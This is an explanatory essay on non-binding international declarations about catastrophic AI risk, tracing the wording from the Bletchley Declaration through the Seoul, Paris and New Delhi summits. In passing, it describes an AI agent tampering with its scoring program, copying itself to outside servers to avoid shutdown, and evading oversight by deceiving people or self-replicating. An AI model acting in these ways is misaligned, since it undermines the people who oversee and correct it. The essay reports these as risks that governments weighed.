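# International declarations on catastrophic and existential risk from AI: what they say, what they change and whether they matter

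## What is a non-binding declaration, and what counts as existential risk?

Since 2023, governments have met at a series of summits on artificial intelligence and issued joint statements about its dangers. The best known is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed it, accepting that the most capable AI models could do catastrophic harm. Further statements followed at summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and in September 2026 the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). None of these texts is a treaty, so a government that ignores one breaks no treaty obligation.

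Governments had already made non-binding statements about AI before the Bletchley declaration. In 2019 they signed up to a recommendation from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, and to principles from the G20 group of large economies (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law*). Both set out ethical principles, whereas the Bletchley declaration addressed catastrophic risk.

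### Treaties and political commitments

Article 2 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", "whatever its particular designation". A text titled "declaration" could therefore, in principle, be a treaty. Lawyers interpret "governed by international law" to mean that the states must have intended to create legal rights and duties between themselves.

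Each state must also consent, and articles 11 to 14 list ways of doing so. A signature is enough if the treaty provides for that or the negotiating states agreed to it. Often they require ratification instead, a later formal act for which many constitutions require a vote in parliament. Once a treaty is in force, article 26 requires the parties to carry it out "in good faith", and article 27 bars a state from using its own national law to justify a failure to do so. Under article 18, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

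A non-binding declaration is a joint text in which governments state views or intentions without creating duties under international law. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that advises the United Nations, took up such texts in 2023. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) presents the first five draft conclusions from the drafting committee, which Fife chaired. Under these conclusions, whether a text is binding depends on what the governments intended. A statement in the text that it is not binding is "normally sufficient" to settle the matter. Otherwise, lawyers weigh other signs together, including the circumstances in which the governments adopted the text and how they behaved afterwards, and no single sign is enough.

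The governments at Bletchley put no disclaimer in their text. Santalova, in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, reports the commission's view that a missing disclaimer does not by itself make a text binding, so the omission proves little. (Courts have had to rule on less obvious cases.)

A declaration can state positions as well as make promises. An older US State Department paper, *International Documents of a Non-Legally Binding Character*, lists several uses for such texts, including stating common positions and "making political commitments to one another". A political commitment is a promise between governments that has political consequences if broken but no legal remedy. Governments make a promise, however loose, when they resolve to cooperate on a risk, whereas affirming that the risk exists only states a position, which they can later contradict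 but can't really break.

"Soft law" usually means norms in non-binding texts that states nonetheless expect one another to follow. Governments disagree about how far the term applies. *First report on non-legally binding international agreements* (Forteau, 2024), written for the International Law Commission, records their comments. Switzerland spoke of "soft law instruments", while Poland asked the commission not to equate the topic with the "very complex and broad issue of soft law". Poland's distinction seems worth keeping, because a declaration becomes soft law only if states go on to treat it as a standard and object when others fall short of it, which they may never do.

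### The verbs

Drafters signal their intent mostly through vocabulary. The State Department's Office of Treaty Affairs, in its *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, warns American negotiators off "shall", "agree" and "undertake". Hill (2024), in *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions*, gives a similar list; Jeremy Hill is a treaty lawyer who advises the British foreign ministry. Put together, their advice looks like this:

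| In a treaty | In a non-binding text |
|---|---|
| shall | should, intend to, expect to |
| agree, undertake | decide, accept |
| Parties | Participants |
| obligations | commitments |
| enter into force | come into operation |

Hill recommends "will" as the non-binding replacement for "shall", but the American office advises against it because the United States may still treat a sentence containing "will" as a legal obligation. Two governments can therefore sign the same sentence and disagree about whether it is legally binding.

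*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) avoids treaty language. It uses "affirm" five times and "resolve" four times, but never "shall", "agree" or "undertake". It also uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, which leaves each government to judge for itself. The UK Government used looser wording in its press release, writing that "countries agreed" that substantial risks may arise.

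A single invented sentence, in both forms, makes the difference easier to see. As a treaty clause it might run:

> Each Party shall test every frontier AI model before its release on that Party's territory, and shall send the results to the other Parties within thirty days.

As a line in a declaration:

> We affirm that developers should test frontier AI models before release, and we resolve to share results as appropriate.

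A government that tests nothing breaches the treaty clause on the day an untested model goes on sale, even if its parliament never gave it the power to test. Under the declaration, it has very little to answer for, and other governments can only complain. Developers are responsible for the testing, "should" is only advice, and the government itself decides whether sharing any results is appropriate.

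Changing the verb alone would not fix this. "We shall share results as appropriate" is treaty language, but it commits a state to almost nothing, since a state that shares nothing can claim that sharing was not appropriate. Legal force and precision are separate, and a non-binding text can specify a date, a number or a named body if governments want it to.

Governments sometimes prefer to leave even an agreement's legal status vague. In his 1977 article *Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements*, the lawyer Oscar Schachter pointed to the wartime agreements of Cairo, Yalta and Potsdam. Observers disagreed about whether the leaders had meant to bind their states, and Schachter suspected "calculated ambiguity".

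### Why governments choose the non-binding form

Treaties take longer than non-binding declarations. States concluded the United Nations convention on treaties in May 1969, and it entered into force in January 1980. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments issued a leaders' declaration on one day and a ministers' statement on the next (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Officials negotiate such texts beforehand, but the texts don't need a parliament's approval afterwards.

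Avoiding ratification matters most to governments that might lose the vote. A US president needs two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) traces a 1972 law to concern in Congress that presidents were bypassing the Senate through executive agreements, which bind the country without a Senate vote. Even when officials are choosing between types of binding agreement, the US State Department tells them to consider how quickly they need to conclude one and whether Congress would have to legislate. A political commitment removes most of these obstacles and much of the scrutiny. In the debates that Forteau collected, the Swiss delegate called the handling of such texts important for democracy as well as for the rule of law.

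Non-binding declarations are also easy to revise. Governments can write a new statement at the next summit without any amendment procedure, which suits a technology that changes within months but also makes it easy to weaken the wording. New countries can join late, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, nearly a year after the summit.

The strongest attraction of a non-binding declaration may be the breadth of support it can win. The United States and China both endorsed the text at Bletchley, as did India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. It is hard to imagine all of them accepting, on the same day, a legal duty to test or restrict their most advanced models. But to win such broad support, the wording has to be acceptable to the most reluctant government.

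### Frontier AI, catastrophe and extinction

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. The governments at Bletchley defined the standard as "today's most advanced models". Taken literally, "today" is November 2023, and nearly every leading model since then has met that standard. Most people update the standard as AI improves, so a model stops counting as frontier AI when better ones arrive. The governments also included some narrow systems whose capabilities could cause harm, which might cover a specialised tool for designing viruses.

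Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large-scale harm from which humanity could still recover, such as a pandemic that kills fifty million people. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term roughly this meaning in 2002. Examples include a pandemic with no survivors and a future in which people survive under a tyranny, human or artificial, that they can never remove.

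Humanity can recover from a catastrophe but not from an existential disaster. After a catastrophe, the survivors can study what went wrong and write better rules. No one can do that after an existential disaster, so a government that takes existential risk seriously has a reason to act on incomplete evidence that it would not have for a recoverable harm.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The term describes how harm comes about but does not specify how severe it is. An AI agent that copies itself to outside servers, where its developer cannot shut it down, is out of control even if the only harm is the cost of the computing it uses. A terrorist could cause a catastrophe without any loss of control by building a weapon with the help of a model that follows instructions. The worst case that many researchers fear combines loss of control with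 extreme harm: a very capable system that nobody can stop and that leaves humanity permanently powerless.

A government can accept catastrophic risk without accepting existential risk. The Bletchley Declaration says there is potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but does not use the words "existential" or "extinction". Campaigners have gone further. *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition by a group of online video creators called Team Human, says AI is potentially the best thing ever to happen to humanity and adds, "It could also be the last." In everyday English, "catastrophic" can include extinction, so an official could endorse the Bletchley sentence with either extinction or cyberattacks on hospitals in mind.

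### Who is making the statement

Many texts about AI risk resemble government declarations but have no government backing. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include trade unions, religious bodies and campaign groups. The Elders, a group of former leaders and other public figures who represent no state, called the biological, chemical and nuclear risks of AI potentially "catastrophic". In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Open letters like these can only ask governments to act. *Red Lines*, a letter of September 2025, called for governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on which uses and behaviours of AI to forbid.

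Companies also make pledges. At Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are promises about how they will build and release their models. Such a pledge can be more concrete than anything a foreign ministry signs, because the company can carry it out directly, but it is not an agreement between states. The views of a company's staff do not commit the company. AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind attended the assembly behind the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, but their attendance did not bind their employers to any promise.

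The main statements by governments and their leaders since 2023 are, in order of date:

- **1–2 November 2023:** the Bletchley Declaration, with 28 countries and the European Union as its original endorsers.
- **21 May 2024:** the Seoul Declaration, from the leaders of ten countries and the European Union.
- **22 May 2024:** the Seoul Ministerial Statement, from 27 countries and the European Union.
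- **16 November 2024:** the affirmation by Presidents Biden and Xi, in Lima, that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **11 February 2025:** the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI from the Paris summit.
- **February 2026:** the declaration from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.
- **21 September 2026:** *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the President of the Republic of Finland published.

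## What does the Bletchley Declaration say about catastrophic harm?

In 2018, years before ChatGPT existed, a House of Lords committee proposed that Britain host an international summit in London on the ethical use of AI, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman. The committee wanted the summit held by the end of 2019, but it did not take place by then.

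In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and argued that Britain could lead a summit on governing AI. The government's summary of that month's talks, reproduced in the forum post *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, lists risks ranging "from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". On 30 May the same three executives signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Sunak announced the summit in June and chose Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War, as the venue.

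Sunak (2023) wanted governments to agree on a description of the danger, arguing in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that countries could not hope to work together on the risks without a shared understanding of them. Some campaigners wanted the summit to go further. The Future of Life Institute, which had called in March for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, sent governments its own draft declaration. In *FLI AI Summit Recommendations* (2023), it asked them to accept "hard law where appropriate".

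### The invitation to China

Sunak's decision to invite China split his party. His predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to him that Beijing sees AI as "a means of state control", and that "no reasonable person" expected China to keep to anything agreed at the summit (HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit* prints much of the letter). She wanted Britain to work with its allies instead, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023).

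Sunak answered that any serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. Ritchie and colleagues add that his team thought an agreement without China would mean far less. On 26 October the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, confirmed that China had accepted its invitation (LBC, *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden*, 2023).

In *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start*, Meyer (2023) quotes Dowden as saying that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions among like-minded countries. On the second day, ten countries and the European Union met the leading AI companies to discuss testing models for safety. The chair's statement from that session, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), does not list China among the governments. So China endorsed the Declaration's description of the risks but had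 no part in the more practical arrangement on testing.

Truss's objection would have had more force against a treaty. China promised so little in the declaration that it could hardly break it, although for the same reason its endorsement is weak evidence of what it will do. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, gave a better argument for the invitation in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He wrote that leaving China out would not have slowed Chinese AI, and that no set of rules would be truly global unless China signed it.

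### Who endorsed it

The 28 countries include all the leading AI powers at the time, along with Kenya, Rwanda, Indonesia, Chile, Israel and Ukraine, but not Russia. British ministers told Parliament that the endorsers represented most of the world's population and economy.

The official text lists "the countries represented", and Sunak said that all of them had signed, so the countries that attended the summit were the same ones that endorsed the declaration. New Zealand was not on the first list because it had no delegation there (RNZ, *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit*, 2023). When it joined on 23 October 2024, its technology minister, Judith Collins, said the declaration "affirms the potential that AI offers for society and for economies" (Scoop, *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*). Her description fits the opening of the text, but it doesn't explain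 why the declaration became famous.

### From the draft to the final wording

Two weeks before the summit, Bloomberg's reporters saw a draft that was circulating among the attendees. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, quoted enough of it to allow a comparison:

| Draft of 16 October | Final text of 1 November |
|---|---|
| AI "must be designed" to be safe | AI "should be designed" to be safe |
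| "The most significant of these risks arise from" misuse or issues of control | "Substantial risks may arise from" misuse or issues of control |
| AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| catastrophic harm from "the most dangerous capabilities" | catastrophic harm from "the most significant capabilities" |
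| a special responsibility for developers of "potentially dangerous" AI | a special responsibility for developers of "potentially harmful" AI |

The negotiators kept the word "catastrophic" but removed "dangerous". The draft passages that Milligan and Deutsch quoted use "dangerous" four times to describe AI capabilities, and the negotiators replaced it once with "significant" and three times with "harm" or "harmful". The British government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), still mentions "potentially dangerous frontier AI capabilities".

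The bigger change is to the passage about AI systems that seek influence for themselves. People who fear extinction from AI often have a similar idea in mind, of a system that gathers power because power is useful for almost any goal. A specialist can still find that idea in the final phrase about alignment, but a minister reading it for the first time probably wouldn't. Bloomberg's report appeared before 25 October, the date by which officials hoped to settle the wording, so it cannot show which governments asked for the changes.

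### The risk paragraph, clause by clause

The Bletchley Declaration turns to frontier AI in its fourth paragraph, after two paragraphs mostly about opportunities and one about risks in daily life. The fourth paragraph first defines the "frontier" and then describes where the risks come from.

The Bletchley Declaration says that "substantial risks may arise from potential intentional misuse", hedging the claim with both "may" and "potential". Misuse means that somebody uses a working model to do harm. The other source of risk it names is "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Researchers use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend. For example, an AI agent that developers reward for high test scores might learn to tamper with the scoring program. The phrase "issues of control" could describe either this kind of alignment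 problem or a complete loss of control.

A week later, British ministers were blunter in a written statement to Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They reported that attendees had found "loss of control" a particularly pressing harm, along with misuse and sudden leaps in capability. However, the statement was summarising the discussions, and those words do not appear in the declaration that was endorsed.

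The governments next explain that these problems exist "in part because those capabilities are not fully understood". This is an unusual admission for 28 countries to make about a product already on sale. If the danger comes partly from ignorance, then research reduces it, and that is a remedy all of them could accept.

The signatories are "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about disinformation, which AI may "amplify". The declaration introduces these as examples with "such as", which leaves room for other fields. Its wording is milder than Sunak's six days earlier, when he warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and that terrorist groups could use the technology. The declaration mentions "biotechnology" but never uses the words "weapon" or "military".

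The declaration became well known for warning that "there is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the "most significant capabilities" of frontier models. This wording is firmer than the earlier sentence about misuse and control, where the governments wrote "may" instead of "there is". But they gave no probability, date or example of such a catastrophe.

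The phrase "either deliberate or unintentional" may be the most useful part of the sentence, because the endorsers accepted that AI could cause a catastrophe nobody intended. A government that later treated the risk as only a matter of terrorists and hackers would contradict a text it endorsed.

In the last sentence of the paragraph, the governments describe "deepening our understanding" of the risks and of possible responses as "especially urgent". They use stronger wording in their third paragraph, on matters such as bias, privacy and deceptive content, where they affirm "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". Taken literally, this means the governments thought it urgent to address everyday harms and to study catastrophic ones. I doubt many delegates intended that ranking, but it is odd in a text that critics accused of neglecting present harms.

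This is the only use of "catastrophic" in the declaration. The text does not contain "existential", "extinction" or related words such as "humanity", "survival", "irreversible" or "superintelligence". An endorser may have had extinction in mind, but the declaration's wording does not prove it.

Martin's account suggests why. He found no agreement at Bletchley about what the problem was. Some participants, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, feared for the survival of the species. Others were optimists, and Meta sent its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, to make their case. Martin placed himself between them, among those who see a series of separate, manageable security problems. All three groups could accept the word "catastrophic". Martin wrote that world leaders would one day have to decide whether to make existential risk the centre of policy, but that "Bletchley was not yet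 that moment".

### The extinction statement of May 2023

Scientists and executives had already warned of "extinction", a stronger word than "catastrophic". They signed the Center for AI Safety's 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the world's most cited computer scientists, and the heads of the three companies that had met Sunak. Professors from Chinese universities signed too. Meta's leaders did not sign, as the organisers pointed out in their *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The organisers kept the text short because they thought experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and they wanted those experts to see how many others shared their concern.

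Sunak quoted the whole sentence in his London speech of 26 October. He added that people need not lose sleep over the risk and that some experts think it will never happen, but he argued that leaders had to take it seriously because so many AI developers were warning about it. The summit's host had therefore used the word "extinction" in public six days before he published a declaration that omits it.

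Unlike the scientists and executives who signed the earlier sentence, the governments that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration can pass laws and spend public money, and they include the United States and China. The declaration also names two ways harm could come about and some fields in which to look for it, and it affirms that the developers of the most powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. The scientists' sentence left these points open, which is partly why it got so many signatures.

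Besides omitting extinction, the Bletchley Declaration does not compare AI with nuclear war or pandemics, or call it a global priority. The comparison matters because states already spend heavily on those dangers, so a finance minister could reasonably ask what equal treatment for AI would cost. The phrase "potential for catastrophic harm" provides no basis for that calculation.

The omission cannot simply be blamed on China. According to Meyer, several Chinese academics at the summit had signed a statement calling for stricter measures against AI's "existential risk to humanity". *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) considers the declaration alongside statements from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In 2024 those scientists warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes",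 which is stronger than the governments' "serious, even catastrophic". However, none of the signatories was speaking for a state, and Meyer noted that the Chinese academics' view was not yet the Chinese government's official position.

### What the endorsers resolved to do

Most of the declaration's plans include a phrase that lets a government do less. The table lists each plan with its qualifiers.

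| Plan | Qualifier |
|---|---|
| Work together for safe AI | Countries "should consider" a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation |
| Identify and understand frontier risks | The agenda covers risks "of shared concern" |
| Act on those risks | "as appropriate" |
| Classify AI risks | "could include"; "where appropriate"; "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" |
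| Cooperate on common principles and codes of conduct | The endorsers only "note the relevance" of this; "where appropriate" |
| Build national policies based on risk | "collaborating as appropriate"; approaches "may differ" with national circumstances and laws |
| Involve a broad range of partners | "should endeavour"; "as appropriate" |
| Support an international network of safety research | No escape phrase, but no budget, members or host either |
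| Sustain a global dialogue and continue research | No escape phrase, but no measure of success |
| Meet again in 2024 | "look forward to" |

The pattern is clearest where the endorsers resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", which puts a condition on acting on the risks but not on learning about them. Research costs less than regulation, and a country can fund it without slowing its own companies, which probably explains why the promise to support a research network has no such condition.

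Some of the qualifiers are reasonable, because Rwanda and the United States do not need the same policies on frontier AI. But the same wording excuses both a country with no frontier developers and one with most of them.

The declaration is even gentler with companies. Its endorsers "encourage" them to be open about their plans to measure and reduce harmful capabilities, and the openness need only be "context-appropriate". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration*, Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, took this as a sign that governments were continuing with voluntary regulation, which he called "very likely to be insufficient". He thought the declaration lagged behind President Biden's executive order of the same week, which used existing American law to place binding requirements on developers.

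The declaration made only a vague promise to meet again, but South Korea agreed to co-host a smaller summit within six months, and France agreed to host the next full one. Outside the declaration, governments at Bletchley also agreed to nominate experts for a scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Bengio.

### First reactions

The British government called the declaration a "landmark" and a "world-first agreement". In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak said that until that week the world had lacked even a shared understanding of the risks. He listed the risks discussed, from bias to "losing control of AI completely", and described the declaration as the first international statement on "the nature of all those risks". This overstates what the declaration says, since it mentions nothing as stark as a complete loss of control. Sunak was more exact in the press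 release, where he praised the leading AI powers for agreeing on "the urgency behind understanding the risks".

A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, disputed that the agreement was new. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, had adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. The commentary also called the Bletchley text "a rather jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes", which is hard to dispute for most of its paragraphs. But the UNESCO recommendation concerned ethics, so the British claim holds up if it means that this was the first joint statement by the leading AI powers that frontier models could do catastrophic harm.

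People who worried about extinction were more pleased with who endorsed the declaration than with its wording. On the Effective Altruism Forum, which is popular with that community, the post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* gave the wording "maybe B+" and rated the number and importance of the endorsers "very good". It noted that the governments had stopped short of mentioning AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power from people, and expressed hope for "agreements with teeth" later.

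One reply explains why endorsing the declaration could matter even though its wording is weak. The commenter says that Ed Husic, Australia's minister for industry and science, dismissed concerns about catastrophic risk in a newspaper article in June 2023, and that in August a senior adviser to his department compared regulating advanced AI to the Wright brothers planning rules for a Mars colony. Husic then represented Australia at Bletchley, and Australia endorsed the declaration. This account, from one sympathetic observer, shows a government formally acknowledging a risk that its own officials had recently mocked, but it doesn't show that Husic changed his mind.

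The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more disappointed. In *On the UK Summit*, he complained that negotiators had softened the language on the most important issues and that the declaration "neglected existential risk". He still considered the summit a success, largely because it had produced promises of two more. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), who researches AI risk at Cambridge, wrote in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* that he found the consensus among countries from Kenya to China "tremendously heartening", and said the test would be cooperation on concrete steps.

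In comments collected by the Science Media Centre on the declaration's first day, two professors disagreed about its focus. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London welcomed a shift away from "science fiction inspired existential risks". Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds thought the declaration concentrated on distant risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks, when deepfakes and biased systems were more urgent. Because the text can be read in such opposite ways, it will not settle much between governments.

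The Labour Party, then in opposition, attacked the gap between Sunak's warnings and his policy. Its technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, said it was "not good enough" to refuse to rush after telling the public about risks "which could end our way of life". Lloyd (2023) reported in *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* that Labour promised binding rules instead. Companies would have to report to the government before training models above a certain capability level, and to run safety tests under independent oversight.

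Sunak conceded at the end of the summit that binding rules would probably be necessary one day. For the moment he preferred voluntary testing because it was quicker than legislation. He had also asked earlier how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". That is a reasonable objection to detailed technical standards, but a weaker one to Labour's proposed duty to report and test, which would supply some of the knowledge he said was missing.

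## How did the wording change at Seoul, Paris and New Delhi?

None of the statements that governments issued at the next three summits contains the word "catastrophic". In Seoul in May 2024, ministers wrote about "severe" risks instead, and described them more exactly than the Bletchley negotiators had. In Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, most of the language about extreme risk disappeared, while the number of endorsing countries rose from 28 to more than 80. Governments may have won the extra support by admitting and promising less, but the evidence for this is mixed.

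### Seoul: leaders and ministers

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the Seoul summit. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration. The ten were the G7 group of large, rich democracies plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement.

The leaders' declaration is the milder of the two by a wide margin. In the copy the Australian Government published, the leaders refer to "the broad range of risks from AI" without naming any, and they treat safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". They mention frontier AI only to recognise its developers' "particular responsibility" and to note the safety pledges companies had just made. In a more practical annex on the science of AI safety, they express a "shared ambition" to build an international research network and list steps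 they might take, such as monitoring safety incidents and sharing information about what models can do.

The ministers used "severe" eight times. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risk from frontier AI "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could create such a risk.

A severe-risk threshold is a level of capability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless safeguards were in place. Suppose governments set one at the point where a model could guide someone who knows only school chemistry through making a nerve agent. Such a model would cross the threshold even if its developer had trained it to refuse, because the ministers defined the threshold by what a model could do without safeguards. The developer could still release the model if the refusals and other protections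 were good enough. A model that crosses the threshold therefore needs safeguards, and is effectively banned only if nobody can build adequate ones.

The ministers suggested basing thresholds on several criteria rather than a single test score. These include a model's "propensities" (what it tends to do, as opposed to what it can do), how well its safeguards resist attack, how widely people use it and how they are likely to misuse it. At Bletchley, governments had mostly placed responsibility for safety on developers. In Seoul, the ministers also recognised their own role in setting up "frameworks for managing risks" and their "increasing role" in promoting outside evaluations of models that could pose severe risks.

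The promise was cautious. Ministers "plan to collaborate", with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit nine months later. A government could keep that promise in full without ever adopting a threshold. The British announcement was bolder, as it had been after Bletchley. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* said that countries were agreeing "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". In the same release, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would set thresholds "where risks become severe", with no stated consequence for crossing them.

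### The two dangers that ministers named

One danger was that a model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. At Bletchley, governments had mentioned only "biotechnology". Naming only non-state actors leaves out governments that use AI in their own weapons programmes, but it also connects the new worry to law that already binds states. The ministers cited the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons and Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep such weapons away from non-state actors. They could probably be so specific because they were extending an old and widely accepted concern to a new tool.

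The other danger the ministers named was that a model might "evade human oversight", for instance by getting around safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human permission. They covered a model's "propensity" to do these things as well as its ability. This passage is the closest any of the summit texts comes to describing loss of control, although it does not use the word "control".

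The passage also partly restores something negotiators had cut from the Bletchley draft, a warning about AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Six months later, ministers from most of the same countries accepted that a model might deceive people or replicate without permission. They were tentative, writing that such risks "could be posed" and that they needed more "empirical data", but they also acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of these systems.

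"Severe" is a weaker word than "catastrophic", since a severe harm need not be very large. But officials can do little with a bare warning of catastrophe, whereas they can design a test for whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen. On the whole, the ministers' statement treats extreme risk more substantively than any other in the series.

China did not endorse the ministers' statement at Seoul. *MLex's Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit (2024)* reported that China attended the ministers' meetings but was not part of the agreements. The British government confirmed that Chinese officials took part in the safety discussions, but it did not say why China had not endorsed the statement. The leaders' declaration includes an appeal to "protect and promote democratic values", which Beijing could hardly have accepted, but the ministers' statement has no such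 phrase.

China, Brazil and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the ministers' statement at Seoul. China may have declined because Seoul's warning was more specific than Bletchley's. Ireland is very unlikely to have objected to the wording, because the EU, of which it is a member, endorsed the statement. Some of the missing endorsements probably reflect which countries sent a minister to Seoul. Mexico and New Zealand were new endorsers, and New Zealand did not endorse the Bletchley Declaration until five months later.

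### Paris: safety as one topic among many

France and India co-chaired the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. The Élysée, the French president's office, published the outcome as the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The governments kept the formula that AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy", commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety, and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". They listed safety first among the questions for "global reflection", ahead of sustainable development, gender equality and intellectual property.

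The Paris statement uses the word "risks" once, in a promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", which mostly means false or misleading content. It does not use the words "frontier", "severe" or "catastrophic". It also does not mention chemical and biological weapons, evasion of oversight, or the thresholds on which ministers at Seoul had hoped to have proposals ready by the Paris summit.

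Most of the new material in the Paris statement concerns who benefits from AI. The governments wanted to narrow digital divides and avoid concentrated markets. Nine countries founded a platform for AI in the public interest, and the endorsers supported a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. They noted that a summit had discussed AI's energy use for the first time. They also backed two United Nations projects, a global dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel. The statement contains little about extreme risk, and some of its material on other subjects caused trouble.

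Governments had settled the text, and left out the language of severe risk, before the Paris summit opened. The Council of the European Union, where the EU's member governments meet, circulated a version on 7 February 2025 with the same single mention of risk as the final statement. Drafters later made only small changes, replacing a sentence about "mapping" existing AI governance with one taking note of discussions in other forums, and adding a list of the platform's founders. The EU's member governments had already voted unanimously for the statement the evening before, in a procedure that the Council labelled "Approval of an NBI", its abbreviation for a non-binding instrument.

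The Paris summit dismayed some people who had welcomed the one at Bletchley. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the declaration, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The United States and Britain refused to sign, though neither did so to defend the language of catastrophic risk.

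### Why the United States and Britain refused

The American delegation did not publish its objections. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the United States did not immediately explain its decision, and the Law Gazette wrote that it had declined to give its reasons. CSIS reported that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. This account is second-hand, but it is plausible given that Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks earlier. Worldcrunch described the statement as the first international document drafted since his return.

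The vice-president's speech is better evidence of the administration's attitude. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) told the delegates that his subject was "AI opportunity", not AI safety, which had been the theme of the Bletchley summit. His four points were that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI must stay free of ideological bias, and that it should create jobs. He also argued that restricting AI would unfairly help the companies already in the lead. His sharpest line was that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (*JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, the Spectator).

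Vance mainly criticised European regulation, especially the EU's rules on online content and data protection. Near the end of his speech he compared AI to a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French hero of the American Revolution, saying it was dangerous in the wrong hands and a tool of liberty in the right ones. He added that his position did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window". But he wanted governments to concentrate on other things, and the statement had already dropped frontier risk, so there was little in it about safety for him to object to. The reported American complaints were about what France and India had replaced frontier risk with.

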